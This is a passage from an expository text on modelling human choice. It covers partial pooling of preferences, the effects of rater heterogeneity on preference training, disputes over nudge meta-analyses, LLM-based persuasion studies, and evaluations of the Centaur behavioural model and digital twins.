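(n × own rate + k × average rate) / (n + k)

where n is the number of evenings on record. To get k, the designers divide the variance of a single choice around a person's own rate by the variance between people. Here k is 0.175/0.0225, or about 8, so the average counts for as much as eight evenings of personal data. A user who picked the clip on one evening out of four gets an estimate of 57 per cent. If the user goes on picking clips at that rate, the estimate falls to 33 per cent after 40 evenings.

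| Evenings on record | Error with everyone's average | Error with own record only | Error with partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 points | 21 points | 12 points |
| 8 | 15 points | 15 points | 11 points |
| 100 | 15 points | 4 points | 4 points |

Designers can also fit one set of parameters to each group of similar people, as SAHELI did when it sorted mothers into 40 groups. This works well if the members of each group are alike, and designers can combine it with partial pooling by using the group's average in the formula. Preference training can also use shared distributions. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) mentions MixDPO, a method that learns how the strength of people's reactions varies across a population.

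Most of these methods need to know which choices came from the same person. Preference training often works with data that don't show this.

### When 60 per cent always prefer A

If 60 per cent of raters always prefer answer A and 40 per cent always prefer answer B, the Bradley-Terry model fits their pooled choices with a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. It would fit the same gap if every rater mildly preferred A and picked it 60 per cent of the time.

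Further training can turn this small gap into a large difference in behaviour. In direct preference optimisation with a drift penalty of 0.1, a common setting, a gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds of giving A by about 58, so a language model that started out giving A and B equally often would end up giving A 98 per cent of the time. That does little harm if everyone mildly prefers A, but if 60 per cent of raters prefer A and 40 per cent prefer B, the 40 per cent almost never get the answer they want.

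A third population would also produce these data. Perhaps 20 per cent of raters firmly prefer A and the rest have no preference, but toss a mental coin because the form makes them choose. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices reveal only the average preference, so no amount of such data can distinguish these populations. Two changes to the questions would do it:

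| Population | Raters' choices of A | Two raters disagree | Same rater, asked twice, disagrees | "No preference", if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% always A, 40% always B | 60% | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone picks A 60% of the time | 60% | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| 20% always A, 80% indifferent | 60% | 48% | 40% | 80% |

The designers need to ask only a small subset of raters twice. If the disagreement is stable, they have a reason to personalise the answers. If it is noise, they can average it out, and if many people have no preference, they may need to ask a better question. Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data that matched their theory. The theory assumes that raters judge afresh the second time, so a rater who remembers and repeats the first answer would appear to have a firm preference.

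### Offering three answers instead of two

Another solution, which works even if each person answers only once, is to have raters choose among three answers instead of two. Suppose half of all raters like long answers and the other half like short ones equally strongly. Between any two answers of different lengths, the votes split evenly, just as they would if nobody cared about length. Now let each rater pick the best of a short, a medium and a long answer, where each step up in length adds 3 points of reward for raters who like long answers and subtracts 3 for the others. Under the Boltzmann rule, the short and long answers each get about 48 per cent of the votes and the medium one gets about 5 per cent. If nobody cared about length, each would get a third.

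*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses a theorem from econometrics to show that one comparison of two answers per person can't identify the mix of hidden preference types, even with infinitely many people, but that one choice per person among three or more answers can identify it. The theorem assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the answers vary enough in those features, and that people's types don't affect which answers they see. Many varied comparisons from the same person would also work, but the number needed grows with the number of features.

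EM-DPO starts with several copies of a language model, one for each assumed type of rater. It estimates how likely each rater is to belong to each type based on how well each copy predicts that rater's choices. Then it retrains each copy on all the data, giving more weight to raters who are more likely to belong to that copy's type, and repeats both steps.

The researchers tested the method on simulated raters who each made one choice and had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites. For the opposites, the best-suited copy predicted 58 per cent of preferences correctly after training on choices among three options. After training on choices between two, it predicted 52 per cent for one and 55 per cent for the other. Training on far more data, with the raters' true personalities labelled, reached 76 and 77 per cent. Choices among three options therefore helped where the theory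 predicted, but a method can still recover the personalities poorly even when its data contain enough information in principle.

### Answers that nobody likes best

A company may want a single language model even if it knows that its users' preferences differ. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show that such a model, when trained on pooled comparisons, learns to rank answers by their average win rate (the Borda count). This is the same ranking that near-copies of an answer can distort, and it can favour an answer that nobody likes much.

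Suppose three equally common types of user rate summaries as follows:

| Type of user | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium ones | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward, but training favours it because it beats each of the others 50.3 per cent of the time. This can happen because a strong preference counts for little more than a weak one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person chooses a summary they rate 4 points higher 98 per cent of the time, and one they rate 1 point higher 73 per cent of the time.

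Shirali and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in a survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. Borda count put the second-least enthusiastic answer first, although each political group ranked it second or third. The least enthusiastic answer had the highest average reward. A modest change in how often each alternative appeared also changed the Borda winner.

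The researchers prove that nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons without further assumptions. Pairing each comparison with another by the same person allows an approximate correction. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) instead makes some assumptions about the population and trains the reward model to predict which answer most people prefer, ignoring the size of the majority. In simulations, this cut disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12 to 8 per cent. But the assumptions matter, because in the example with the summaries most people prefer the one with the lower average reward.

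Designers may also reject average reward as a goal, since it can favour a large group over a small one. Chidambaram and colleagues instead minimise the largest regret of any group, where regret is the reward a group loses by not having its own model. In simulations based on opinion polls from four countries, this reduced the largest regret from 3.18 with ordinary training to 1.73. All the remaining regret was Mexico's. Designers cannot determine mathematically whether this is fairer than a higher average reward.

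### People outside the usual samples

A model that fits its raters well may fail for other people. In *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010), Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan argued that psychologists make claims about all humans after studying mostly people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, who are often unusual. One of their examples is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. In earlier experiments in 15 small-scale societies, average offers ranged from 26 per cent among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 per cent among the whalers of Lamalera in Indonesia, while university students usually offer 40 to 50 per cent. *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration* criticises the samples used in research on climate behaviour for the same reason.

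Some patterns of choice hold across many countries. Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 experiments with 4,098 people in 19 countries (*Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, 2020). The results replicated for 94 per cent of the questions, though some effects were smaller. In *The globalizability of temporal discounting* (2022), Ruggeri's group studied choices between money now and money later, with 13,629 people in 61 countries. They found the same departures from a constant discount rate in every country. For example, people were more patient about large sums than about small ones.

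These studies are good evidence that a designer can use the same form of model in many countries, but much weaker evidence for using the same parameters. People in two countries may both weigh losses more heavily than gains, but by different amounts, and in the second study people's choices varied with economic inequality and their financial circumstances. When a product moves to a new country, a designer could therefore keep the formulas of prospect theory but should estimate the parameters again. Neither study provides much evidence about societies like the Machiguenga.

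### The disputed average effect of a nudge

Differences between people and settings also matter for nudges, which change how a choice is presented without changing the options or their prices. One example is making pension enrolment the default. In 2022, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which would make nudges fairly powerful.

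However, researchers are more likely to publish successes than failures. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, estimated that the average falls to 0.04 after correcting for this. "No evidence" in the title means that, across all the nudges, the data were about as probable with an average effect as without one, so they didn't settle whether there is one. The evidence did count against an average effect for nudges that provide information or reminders, but was undecided for those that change the structure of a choice, such as defaults. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, estimated a corrected average of −0.01.

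Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that both corrections assume the true effects follow a bell curve. Few studies in the data report negative effects, so a bell curve centred near zero implies that many negative results went unpublished. But perhaps negative results are rare because most nudges do almost nothing, a few work well and hardly any backfire. The published results can't show which explanation is right.

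This is a fair criticism of the near-zero average. The article's alternative, averaging only the positive effects, is less helpful. It gives 0.26 under one correction and 0.44 under the other. But if the effects followed a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the positive ones would average 0.40 even though half the nudges would backfire. A designer who can't tell in advance which nudges will work needs the average over all of them.

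Better evidence comes from government nudge units, which have less reason to hide failures. *The Power and Peril of Precise vs. Round Health Message Interventions* cites a comparison in which nudges had an average effect of 8.7 percentage points in trials published in academic journals and 1.4 points in the units' own trials. The average effect in practice is therefore probably positive but small.

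Both sides of the dispute agree that the effects of nudges vary a lot. Replication Index calculates a standard deviation of 0.3 from Maier and colleagues' model. With that figure and the group's average effect, about 30 per cent of nudges would have a positive effect of at least 0.2, and about 21 per cent would backfire by at least as much. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, criticised averaging such different interventions. Maier's group agreed in the *Rejoinder* on Bayesian Spectacles that the variation is important.

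Designers can use differences in how people respond only if they can predict them, and obvious categories may not help. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* combined 89 studies of messages that try to improve people's health by telling them how others behave. The average effect disappeared after correction and effects varied widely, but neither the population nor the type of message explained the differences.

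*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The effects were small, occurred mostly among people who were not sceptical about climate change, and depended on the outcome measured. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation increased support for climate policies by 2.6 per cent, but no intervention increased the effort people put into a tree-planting task, and several reduced it. Because all the interventions were tested in the same experiment, selective publication can't explain these differences.

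### Personalised messages

Even though people respond so differently, there is only weak evidence that a message written for one person works better than one written for everyone. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had GPT-4 write political messages for 8,587 people. The messages changed opinions, but tailoring them to a reader's personal details did not make them significantly more persuasive. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), a much larger experiment with nearly 77,000 people, Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation mattered less than how developers trained and prompted the language model.

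One experiment did find a benefit from personalisation. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent moved towards its position were 81 per cent higher than in debates between humans. Without those facts, GPT-4's advantage was smaller and not statistically significant. This experiment was far smaller than the other two, so it is better evidence that personalisation sometimes helps than that it usually does.

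Two people can hold opposite opinions on a tax and still move by the same amount when they read the same good argument, so the weak results don't show that people are alike. Someone choosing an argument may not need to know how the two differ, although someone predicting their opinions would. A company's data may also contain too little information about how a person responds to arguments. A generic message is therefore a sensible baseline for any system that is claimed to personalise persuasion.

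### Three traits and ten game roles

In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026) make the strongest recent case for a simple model of many people. They describe a person with a few numbers, called a type vector, and ask a language model to act accordingly. For example, they tell GPT-4.1 that it is a player with an altruism of 2 out of 5 and a risk aversion of 4 out of 5, give it the rules of a game, and record its choice. Five traits at five levels each give 3,125 possible vectors, and three traits give 125.

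The human data consist of 119,147 decisions by 78,657 people from more than 35 countries. For each game role, the researchers looked for the mixture of types whose choices came closest to the distribution of human choices. Risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust were enough for a close match in most roles, and adding other traits improved it only slightly.

This is less impressive than the number of decisions suggests. The researchers fitted a separate mixture for each role, and a mixture of 125 simulated players can fairly easily imitate a spread of choices. Good fits in each role do not show that the same people, described by the same three numbers, account for all ten roles. The data could hardly show that for most participants, since 55,022 of them made only one decision.

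A harder test gave each of the 1,734 people who had played at least five roles a single vector for all their roles. Without any traits, GPT-4.1's choices typically differed from a person's by 29 per cent of the available range. One trait reduced this to 13 per cent, and using more than three helped little. For 448 people, about a quarter, no vector brought the difference within 10 per cent.

The researchers also tried irrelevant traits, such as a fondness for the smell of old books. Even one such trait produced a better match than none, because it made GPT-4.1's choices vary and gave the researchers more simulated players to choose from. Adding more helped little, and the economic traits fitted clearly better.

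For the most persuasive result, the researchers inferred each person's vector from some games and used it to predict that person's choice in another. The errors were 11 per cent larger than those of a machine-learning model trained on other people's choices in that same game. Using a randomly selected person's choice as the prediction gave errors 43 per cent larger than the model's. The 11 per cent figure makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the researchers picked the number of traits that worked best for each game.

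The ten roles cover only part of human behaviour. In three of them, a player divides money with a stranger or decides which division to accept. Two are the investor and the banker in a game of trust. In the others, players contribute to a shared project, fish in common waters, choose how much oil to produce, try to guess two thirds of the average guess, or open boxes, one of which contains a bomb. Every decision is a single number under clearly stated rules. Unlike users of the video app, players don't have to wait for a reward, break a habit, or find out what they like.

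The participants were also mostly university students playing in class, often without real money. Students in 35 countries may resemble each other more than they resemble their neighbours, so including many countries doesn't resolve Henrich's criticism. The main analyses pool the countries, so they don't show whether three traits work equally well in each. Jackson and colleagues also warn that a good fit doesn't show people's motives, since the word "trust" in a prompt may affect a language model in ways that have little to do with human trust.

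Taken at face value, the study suggests that a few traits can describe many people, but that people differ in how much of each trait they have. It therefore doesn't support using one set of parameters for everyone. The best-fitting vectors formed fewer than a dozen clusters, including one of risk-averse people who care about fairness and another of strategic risk-seekers. This is a good argument for partial pooling, at least in simple games.

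### Treating people as typical members of a group

Designers often infer a person's traits from age, gender or nationality instead of measuring them. This can exaggerate differences between groups. Suppose 60 per cent of one group prefer documentaries to clips, and 60 per cent of another group of the same size prefer clips. An app that recommends whatever most of a user's group prefers will be right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if it ignored the groups. But everyone in one group will get documentaries and everyone in the other will get clips, even though the groups' preferences differ by only 20 percentage points.

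Language models also tend to understate how much people differ. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2025), Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson asked four models to answer as members of 16 demographic groups, and compared the answers with those of 3,200 people. The simulated answers varied less than the real ones, and for some groups they were closer to what outsiders imagine than to what members said. The researchers attribute this to training, because online text seldom states its author's identity, so a mention of a group often comes from someone outside it, and because training rewards likely answers over the full range of real ones. More varied sampling reduced the problem but didn't remove it, though the models tested are now old.

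Ignoring groups has drawbacks too. If 90 per cent of users belong to one group, a single average mostly describes that group, and everyone else gets recommendations that suit the majority. When a mother has just enrolled, a system such as SAHELI also has little information about her beyond her group. Whether relying on groups is acceptable depends partly on how much harm a mistake does. An unnecessary call takes a few minutes of a mother's time, but a reliable borrower may lose a house if a bank rejects them because of a group average.

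Designers can reduce the risk by recommending a mixture that reflects the group's actual tastes and by giving a person's own behaviour more weight as it accumulates. With the k of 8 from the video app, a group's average would count for two thirds of the estimate after four evenings and one sixth after 40. The second method doesn't work for a system that decides about each person only once, such as one that screens job applicants, because the person's own record never replaces the group average.

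## Learning a model of human choice from data

Partial pooling estimates each person's parameters from data, but designers still choose the formula. With enough recorded choices, they can learn the formula from the data too. They train a flexible model, usually a neural network, to predict those choices, without specifying in advance how people weigh losses or how consistently they choose.

### Ten thousand pairs of gambles

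Gambles are a good test of this approach because psychologists and economists have proposed many formulas for how people choose between them. Until 2021 the largest data set covered fewer than 300 choice problems, which is too few for a neural network to learn much. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected choices on 9,831 problems. Each problem was a pair of gambles with stated payoffs and probabilities, and participants received real money based on one randomly selected choice.

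The researchers built a series of networks, each free to learn only what a particular theory leaves open. In one of the simplest, the value of a gamble is

value = sum of u(payoff) × probability

and the Boltzmann rule turns the two gambles' values into the probability of choosing each. Economists usually propose a formula for u, the subjective value of a sum of money, but here a small network learns it. Another network also learns the decision weights of prospect theory. The least constrained network takes in every payoff and probability from both gambles and puts out a choice probability directly.

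| What the network can learn | Problems on which it favours the same gamble as most people |
|---|---|
| How people value money | 81.4% |
| How people value money and weigh probabilities (prospect theory) | 82.3% |
| Any relation between the two gambles and the choice | 84.8% |
| When to use each of two value curves and two probability curves | 84.2% |

These figures are for problems the networks had not seen in training. The unconstrained network removes about one in seven of the errors that remain under prospect theory. This gain is modest, but none of the 21 other well-known theories the researchers tried did better than prospect theory on these data.

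Much of the gain came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other. Prospect theory gives a gamble the same value whatever the alternative is, so no choice of curves can reproduce this effect. The unconstrained network can, but it doesn't explain what people are doing. The researchers looked for the problems where it most outperformed a simpler theory, and used what they found to build the model in the last row of the table. That model has two value curves, one that treats gains and losses alike and one with loss aversion. It also has two sets of decision weights, one that matches the stated probabilities and one that exaggerates small ones. Two networks take both gambles as input and set how much each curve and each set of weights contributes. The model is nearly as accurate as the unconstrained network, needs less data, and consists of parts that an economist would recognise.

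Theory still has an advantage when data are scarce. When the data included only as many choice problems as earlier experiments had used, hand-designed models tended to beat learned ones. The learned models did better only as the data grew. A company with a few hundred records of customers' pension choices may therefore do better with prospect theory than with a neural network.

### Turning a language model into a behavioural model

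A network trained on payoffs and probabilities can't predict whether someone will watch a documentary, but a language model can try to predict any choice that can be described in words. Designers can get these predictions from a language model in three ways.

The easiest method is prompting. The designers describe the clip and the documentary to the language model and ask which one a viewer would pick. They can repeat the question many times and count the answers, or read the probability that the model gives to each answer. The prediction depends on what the model learned about people from its training text.

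Fine-tuning changes the language model itself. The designers write out records of real choices as text and adjust the model's weights to reduce the average of

loss = −log(probability given to what the person chose)

Preference training uses this loss too, but it computes the probability from the difference between two scores. Assigning each of two options a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a perfect prediction gives 0.

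Conditioning puts information about one person, such as an interview or a set of survey answers, into the prompt without changing the language model's weights. The model then answers as that person. Designers can combine these methods, for example by fine-tuning a model to use such information well.

### Expecting people to be too rational

Prompting needs no data on choices, so of all the methods it depends most on what the language model already assumes about people. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, tested those assumptions by asking five language models from 2024 to predict which gamble a person would take, using Peterson's 9,831 problems.

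When the language models reasoned step by step before answering, they mostly predicted that people would choose the option with the higher expected value. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with that rule, compared with 0.48 for people's real choices. Suppose the options are 50 dollars for certain and an even chance of 110 dollars or nothing. The gamble is worth 55 dollars on average, so the rule predicts that everyone will take it, though many people would prefer the certain 50. The correlation with the rule tended to be higher for stronger models, ranging from 0.57 for the smallest version of Llama 3 to more than 0.9 for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o.

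When the models reasoned step by step, the researchers collected only one answer per problem, so each prediction was all or nothing. This probably makes the models look somewhat more rational than a crowd of people, whose choices split. It can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern was similar when the researchers asked what share of people would choose each gamble. Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were less rational but not much more accurate. GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in that test, sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities altogether. Oddly, when the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers came closer to what people had chosen.

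Liu and colleagues also tested the language models on inferring preferences from choices. In an earlier psychology experiment, participants had ranked 47 choices between bundles of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked one particular sweet. For instance, giving up two other sweets to get it is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else is on offer. People's rankings closely matched those of a model that infers the chooser's utilities by assuming the chooser follows the Boltzmann rule. GPT-4o's rankings had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. The correlation was 0.87 in a version with electric shocks instead of sweets, where people were less consistent with that model.

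Language models and people both overestimate how rationally people behave. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is why simulated people can seem realistic, since an observer who expects rational behaviour won't notice that the simulated people are too rational. If a language model used to infer goals wrongly concludes that an impatient person doesn't value a distant reward, a human reviewer may well agree, because the reviewer also assumes that the person is acting rationally.

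Evidence suggests that newer language models still have the problem. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) had two sizes of Qwen3, a model from 2025, predict people's choices in a range of psychological tasks. Versions that reasoned before answering did worse than the base versions in every comparison. This doesn't show that they expected people to be too rational, because the loss also penalises overconfidence. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) cite a similar finding from the same year. Language models of many families and sizes behaved less like people after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant. Designers who want to predict people may therefore do better with a language model without this training than with a more capable assistant.

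### How Centaur learned from 160 experiments

Fine-tuning on human choices can correct such biases, if the choices cover enough situations. The best-known attempt is Centaur. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes it as able to predict behaviour in any experiment that can be put into words. The researchers' dataset, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices made by 60,092 people in 160 psychological experiments. The tasks include gambling, memorising, learning categories and choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts.

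The researchers wrote out each participant's whole session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw, what they chose and what happened next. To build Centaur, they started from Llama 3.1, an open language model with 70 billion parameters. They kept those parameters fixed and trained a set of added ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number. Only the words that recorded a person's choice counted towards the loss, so training did not reward Centaur for predicting the instructions. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

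The researchers kept back a tenth of the participants for testing, and then tried experiments that were not in the training data. This table gives the average loss, where lower is better:

| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar game with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
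| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Questions on logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

In the first row, Centaur's loss means that it typically gave a probability of about 64 per cent to what the person did, compared with 57 per cent for the specialised models. It beat them in all but one experiment. Even for the "new people", its input included any earlier choices the person had made in the same session.

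The other rows test how far the learning carries over to new games. The second adapts a game in which players first choose a spaceship, which usually takes them to a particular planet, and then choose an alien who may have treasure. In the new version, players travel by flying carpet, but the rules are the same. The third uses a game with three slot machines, which changes the rules only slightly because the training data included games with two and with more than three.

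Only the logic questions came from a kind of task that the researchers had left out of the training data entirely, and the evidence is weakest for these questions. Centaur improved on Llama, but its loss of 1.65 is high. Random guessing would have scored 1.61 if each question had five possible answers, as in the law school admission test that the questions came from. Binz and colleagues also report good results on six further types of experiment, including moral dilemmas and economic games.

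Predicting the next choice is easier than producing a whole session, because each prediction can draw on the person's real choices so far, which keeps errors from building up. The researchers therefore had Centaur play some games alone, with its own choices fed back to it. In one slot-machine game it scored 54.1 points on average, close to people's 52.8, and explored unfamiliar options about as much as people do. In the spaceship game, its simulated players varied much as real ones do. Some repeated choices that had just been rewarded, some planned ahead, and others mixed the two.

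### Removing the instructions

Good predictions on these tests don't show which parts of the text Centaur uses. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and changed the text. In one version they deleted the instructions, in another they deleted everything except the sequence of choices, and in the third they replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J. A model that followed that order would answer J every time and predict people's choices badly.

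Centaur's predictions did not follow the replacement instructions. With the original instructions removed or replaced, it still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. Given only the sequence of choices, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues instead of understanding the task. Xie and Zhu had reached a similar conclusion in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. In their tests, Centaur beat specialised models without being shown any task, but did worse on other tasks without access to earlier choices.

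The instruction to answer J is a weaker test than it seems. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant did, and the text after the instruction still showed a participant pressing other keys. A good forecaster who read that text would conclude that the participant was ignoring the instruction, and would disregard it when predicting the next choice.

The deletions are better evidence, but earlier choices can be informative for good reasons. Suppose a person has pressed J nine times in ten because J pays well. A model that predicts they will continue at that rate has an average loss of 0.33, less than half that of a coin toss, without any information about what J does. The prediction relies on a real regularity in the person's behaviour, but it fails when the payouts change or when the person has not yet made any choices, and designers often care about those cases.

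Centaur did not rely on this regularity alone, since it always did significantly better with the original text in Liu and Ding's own tests. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen smaller language models on Psych-101 and removed different parts of the text in about 30 experiments. In one condition they kept the person's choices and the layout of each sentence but replaced what the person had seen and what had happened after each choice with placeholders. This removed about 76 per cent of what the models had gained from training and left them below chance. Shuffling the rounds made a difference in a task where each round depended on earlier answers, but not in one where the rounds were independent. Oh and Gobet did not test Centaur itself, but they used the same data and training method, so Centaur is unlikely to depend on choice history as heavily as the first critics suggested.

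Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* quotes Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who thinks Liu and Ding have shifted the burden of proof without refuting the programme. Live Science asked Binz's group about the criticism but had received no reply when it published.

### Does Centaur explain the mind?

Much of the dispute is about whether a model that predicts behaviour this well also shows how people think. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) say that it does not, and call Centaur a step towards a model of "behavior sans cognition". They argue that a theory of the mind has to propose mechanisms, and that mechanisms rule out some behaviour. For example, no serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists of words better than short ones. Centaur could learn to predict such people as easily as real ones if trained on such data, so its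 success with real data is weak evidence about how memory works.

Orr and colleagues also point out that the experiment was different for Centaur than for the participants. People saw pictures and had to react in time, while Centaur was given a written description afterwards. Nobody had tested whether people would behave the same way with the written version.

Jeffery Bowers and colleagues make a related objection in *Centaur: A model without a theory*. They write that Centaur behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment because it lacks the basic limits of human cognition. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that in their tests, the model's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's.

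Binz has conceded part of this, agreeing in The New York Times (2025) that Centaur does not yet offer a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box". He hopes that it can serve as a benchmark for theories. In the paper's example of this use, people chose between products based on expert ratings. A language model generated a simple strategy that explained the choices better than three strategies from the original study. Centaur still predicted the choices better than the new strategy did, so the researchers knew there was a pattern left to find and used Centaur's predictions to look for it. The strategy is the theory in this example, and Centaur shows where it falls short, as the unconstrained network did for Peterson and colleagues.

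Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, tried to put a number on how much Centaur resembles a mind. For the spaceship game they listed four features that theories of human learning require:

- learning a little from each result as it comes in
- planning with an explicit map of which ship goes where
- keeping information in memory between the two choices
- having a memory that holds only a few items

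They judge that Centaur has only the third, and they score its overall cognitive plausibility at 0.42 out of 1. The list of features is more informative than the score, which depends heavily on how they built the scale. For instance, a quarter of the score is for generality, and half of that quarter is for sensing and moving, which a text-only model can't do.

Da Pelo and colleagues also argue that Centaur's predictions are not unusual, because ordinary language models can match them. They gave five general models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a document about the rewards in the spaceship game and had them predict 300 human decisions. The average losses were between 0.54 and 0.58, not far above Centaur's 0.51. They call the comparison approximate because they had to estimate the models' probabilities by asking each question 150 times.

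In a control experiment, the researchers removed the current round's reward from the document, and the loss rose to 0.67 for one general model and 0.69 for another, about the same as guessing at random. Players learn the reward only after they choose, so the general models seem to have had information that the players lacked. Their lower loss with the reward included is therefore weak evidence that they can do what Centaur does.

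### Does it predict choices in new situations?

A designer who wants to forecast what people will do may not care whether a model thinks like a person, as long as its forecasts hold up outside the training data. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) concludes that nobody can assume they will. In that study, Centaur matched people's answers better than two older GPT models did, but the paper argues that success on one set of questions gives no theoretical reason to expect success on different ones. It recommends testing language models against people again for every new domain and research question.

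Oh and Gobet measured how large the drop can be. Their fourteen fine-tuned models performed almost equally well at predicting new people's choices in experiments from the training data, and one with 0.6 billion parameters could match a 70-billion-parameter copy of Centaur. All fourteen beat the best language model without fine-tuning. On 18 experiments not in the training data, the larger models were clearly better than the smaller ones, and only three of the fourteen beat the best model without fine-tuning. So for a new kind of choice, fine-tuning on a large collection of old experiments may help less than starting from a better language model.

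Asano and colleagues found something similar when they tested whether a person's behaviour in one task helps predict their behaviour in another. They couldn't use Psych-101 for this test, because it doesn't record which participants took part in more than one experiment. Instead, they recruited 591 Americans, each of whom did tasks from two of four categories: learning from rewards, weighing risks and delays, recognising patterns, and dealing with other people. They then trained a model, Cross-Centaur, to predict a person's choices in one task from their choices in another.

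When the first task came from a different category, Cross-Centaur's average loss on choices about risk and delay was 0.72. Centaur's was 0.80, worse than the 0.75 of a small language model with no fine-tuning on human choices. Cross-Centaur's gain depended on having the right person's earlier choices, so it had learned something about individuals and not only about the tasks. But the gain was small, so knowing how a person plays a slot machine helps only a little in predicting whether they will wait for a larger reward.

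### Digital twins

A digital twin is a language model that answers as one particular person, usually after conditioning on what that person has said about themselves. Its accuracy can be measured for a group or for each individual. Suppose 60 people out of 100 would buy a product. If a random 60 of their twins answer yes, the twins match the group total exactly but predict only 52 individuals correctly on average. If all 100 twins answer yes, they predict 60 individuals correctly but greatly overestimate the total. A company forecasting sales needs accuracy about the group, while one deciding what to offer a given customer needs accuracy about the individual.

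In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues built digital twins of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. The twins matched their originals' answers to about 69 per cent of questions from a long-running social survey. People who retook the survey two weeks later repeated about 81 per cent of their own answers, so the twins did about 85 per cent as well as the people. Twins built only from basic facts such as age and gender scored about 71 per cent by the same measure. To compare results at the group level, the researchers repeated five published experiments with both the people and the twins. The effect sizes in the two groups were almost perfectly correlated, though five experiments is a very small sample.

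A later and broader test was less encouraging. In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues ran 19 studies with a panel of Americans and their digital twins, and compared them on 164 outcomes. The correlation between a person's answers and their twin's averaged about 0.2, so the twins accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation between people. The twins' answers also varied less than people's, as other researchers have found with simulated demographic groups. Giving the twins detailed information about each person helped to predict who would score higher than whom, but it did not substantially improve predictions of the group's average answer.

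The two studies conflict less than they seem to. When most people give the same answer to a question, a twin that also gives it will be right most of the time, even without any information about the individual. Agreement of 69 per cent is therefore compatible with a low correlation. The second study also covered a wider range of behaviour, for which an interview or an earlier survey may contain little relevant information.

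Companies already sell forecasts of this kind. In December 2025 TechCrunch reported that Aaru, a start-up that uses thousands of simulated people to replace surveys and focus groups, had raised money at a headline valuation of one billion dollars. The valuation is evidence of demand for these forecasts but doesn't show that they are accurate. Most market research is about groups, and Peng and colleagues' results suggest that clients should ask what the detailed twins add to a much cheaper prompt about the average customer.

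### Assumptions that move into the data

Learning from data removes some assumptions. Peterson's unconstrained network could be trained without assuming that people value each gamble separately or that the Boltzmann rule describes their mistakes. Centaur doesn't need a separate theory for each experiment. In both cases, however, the choice of what to record shapes the model in some of the ways the formula used to.

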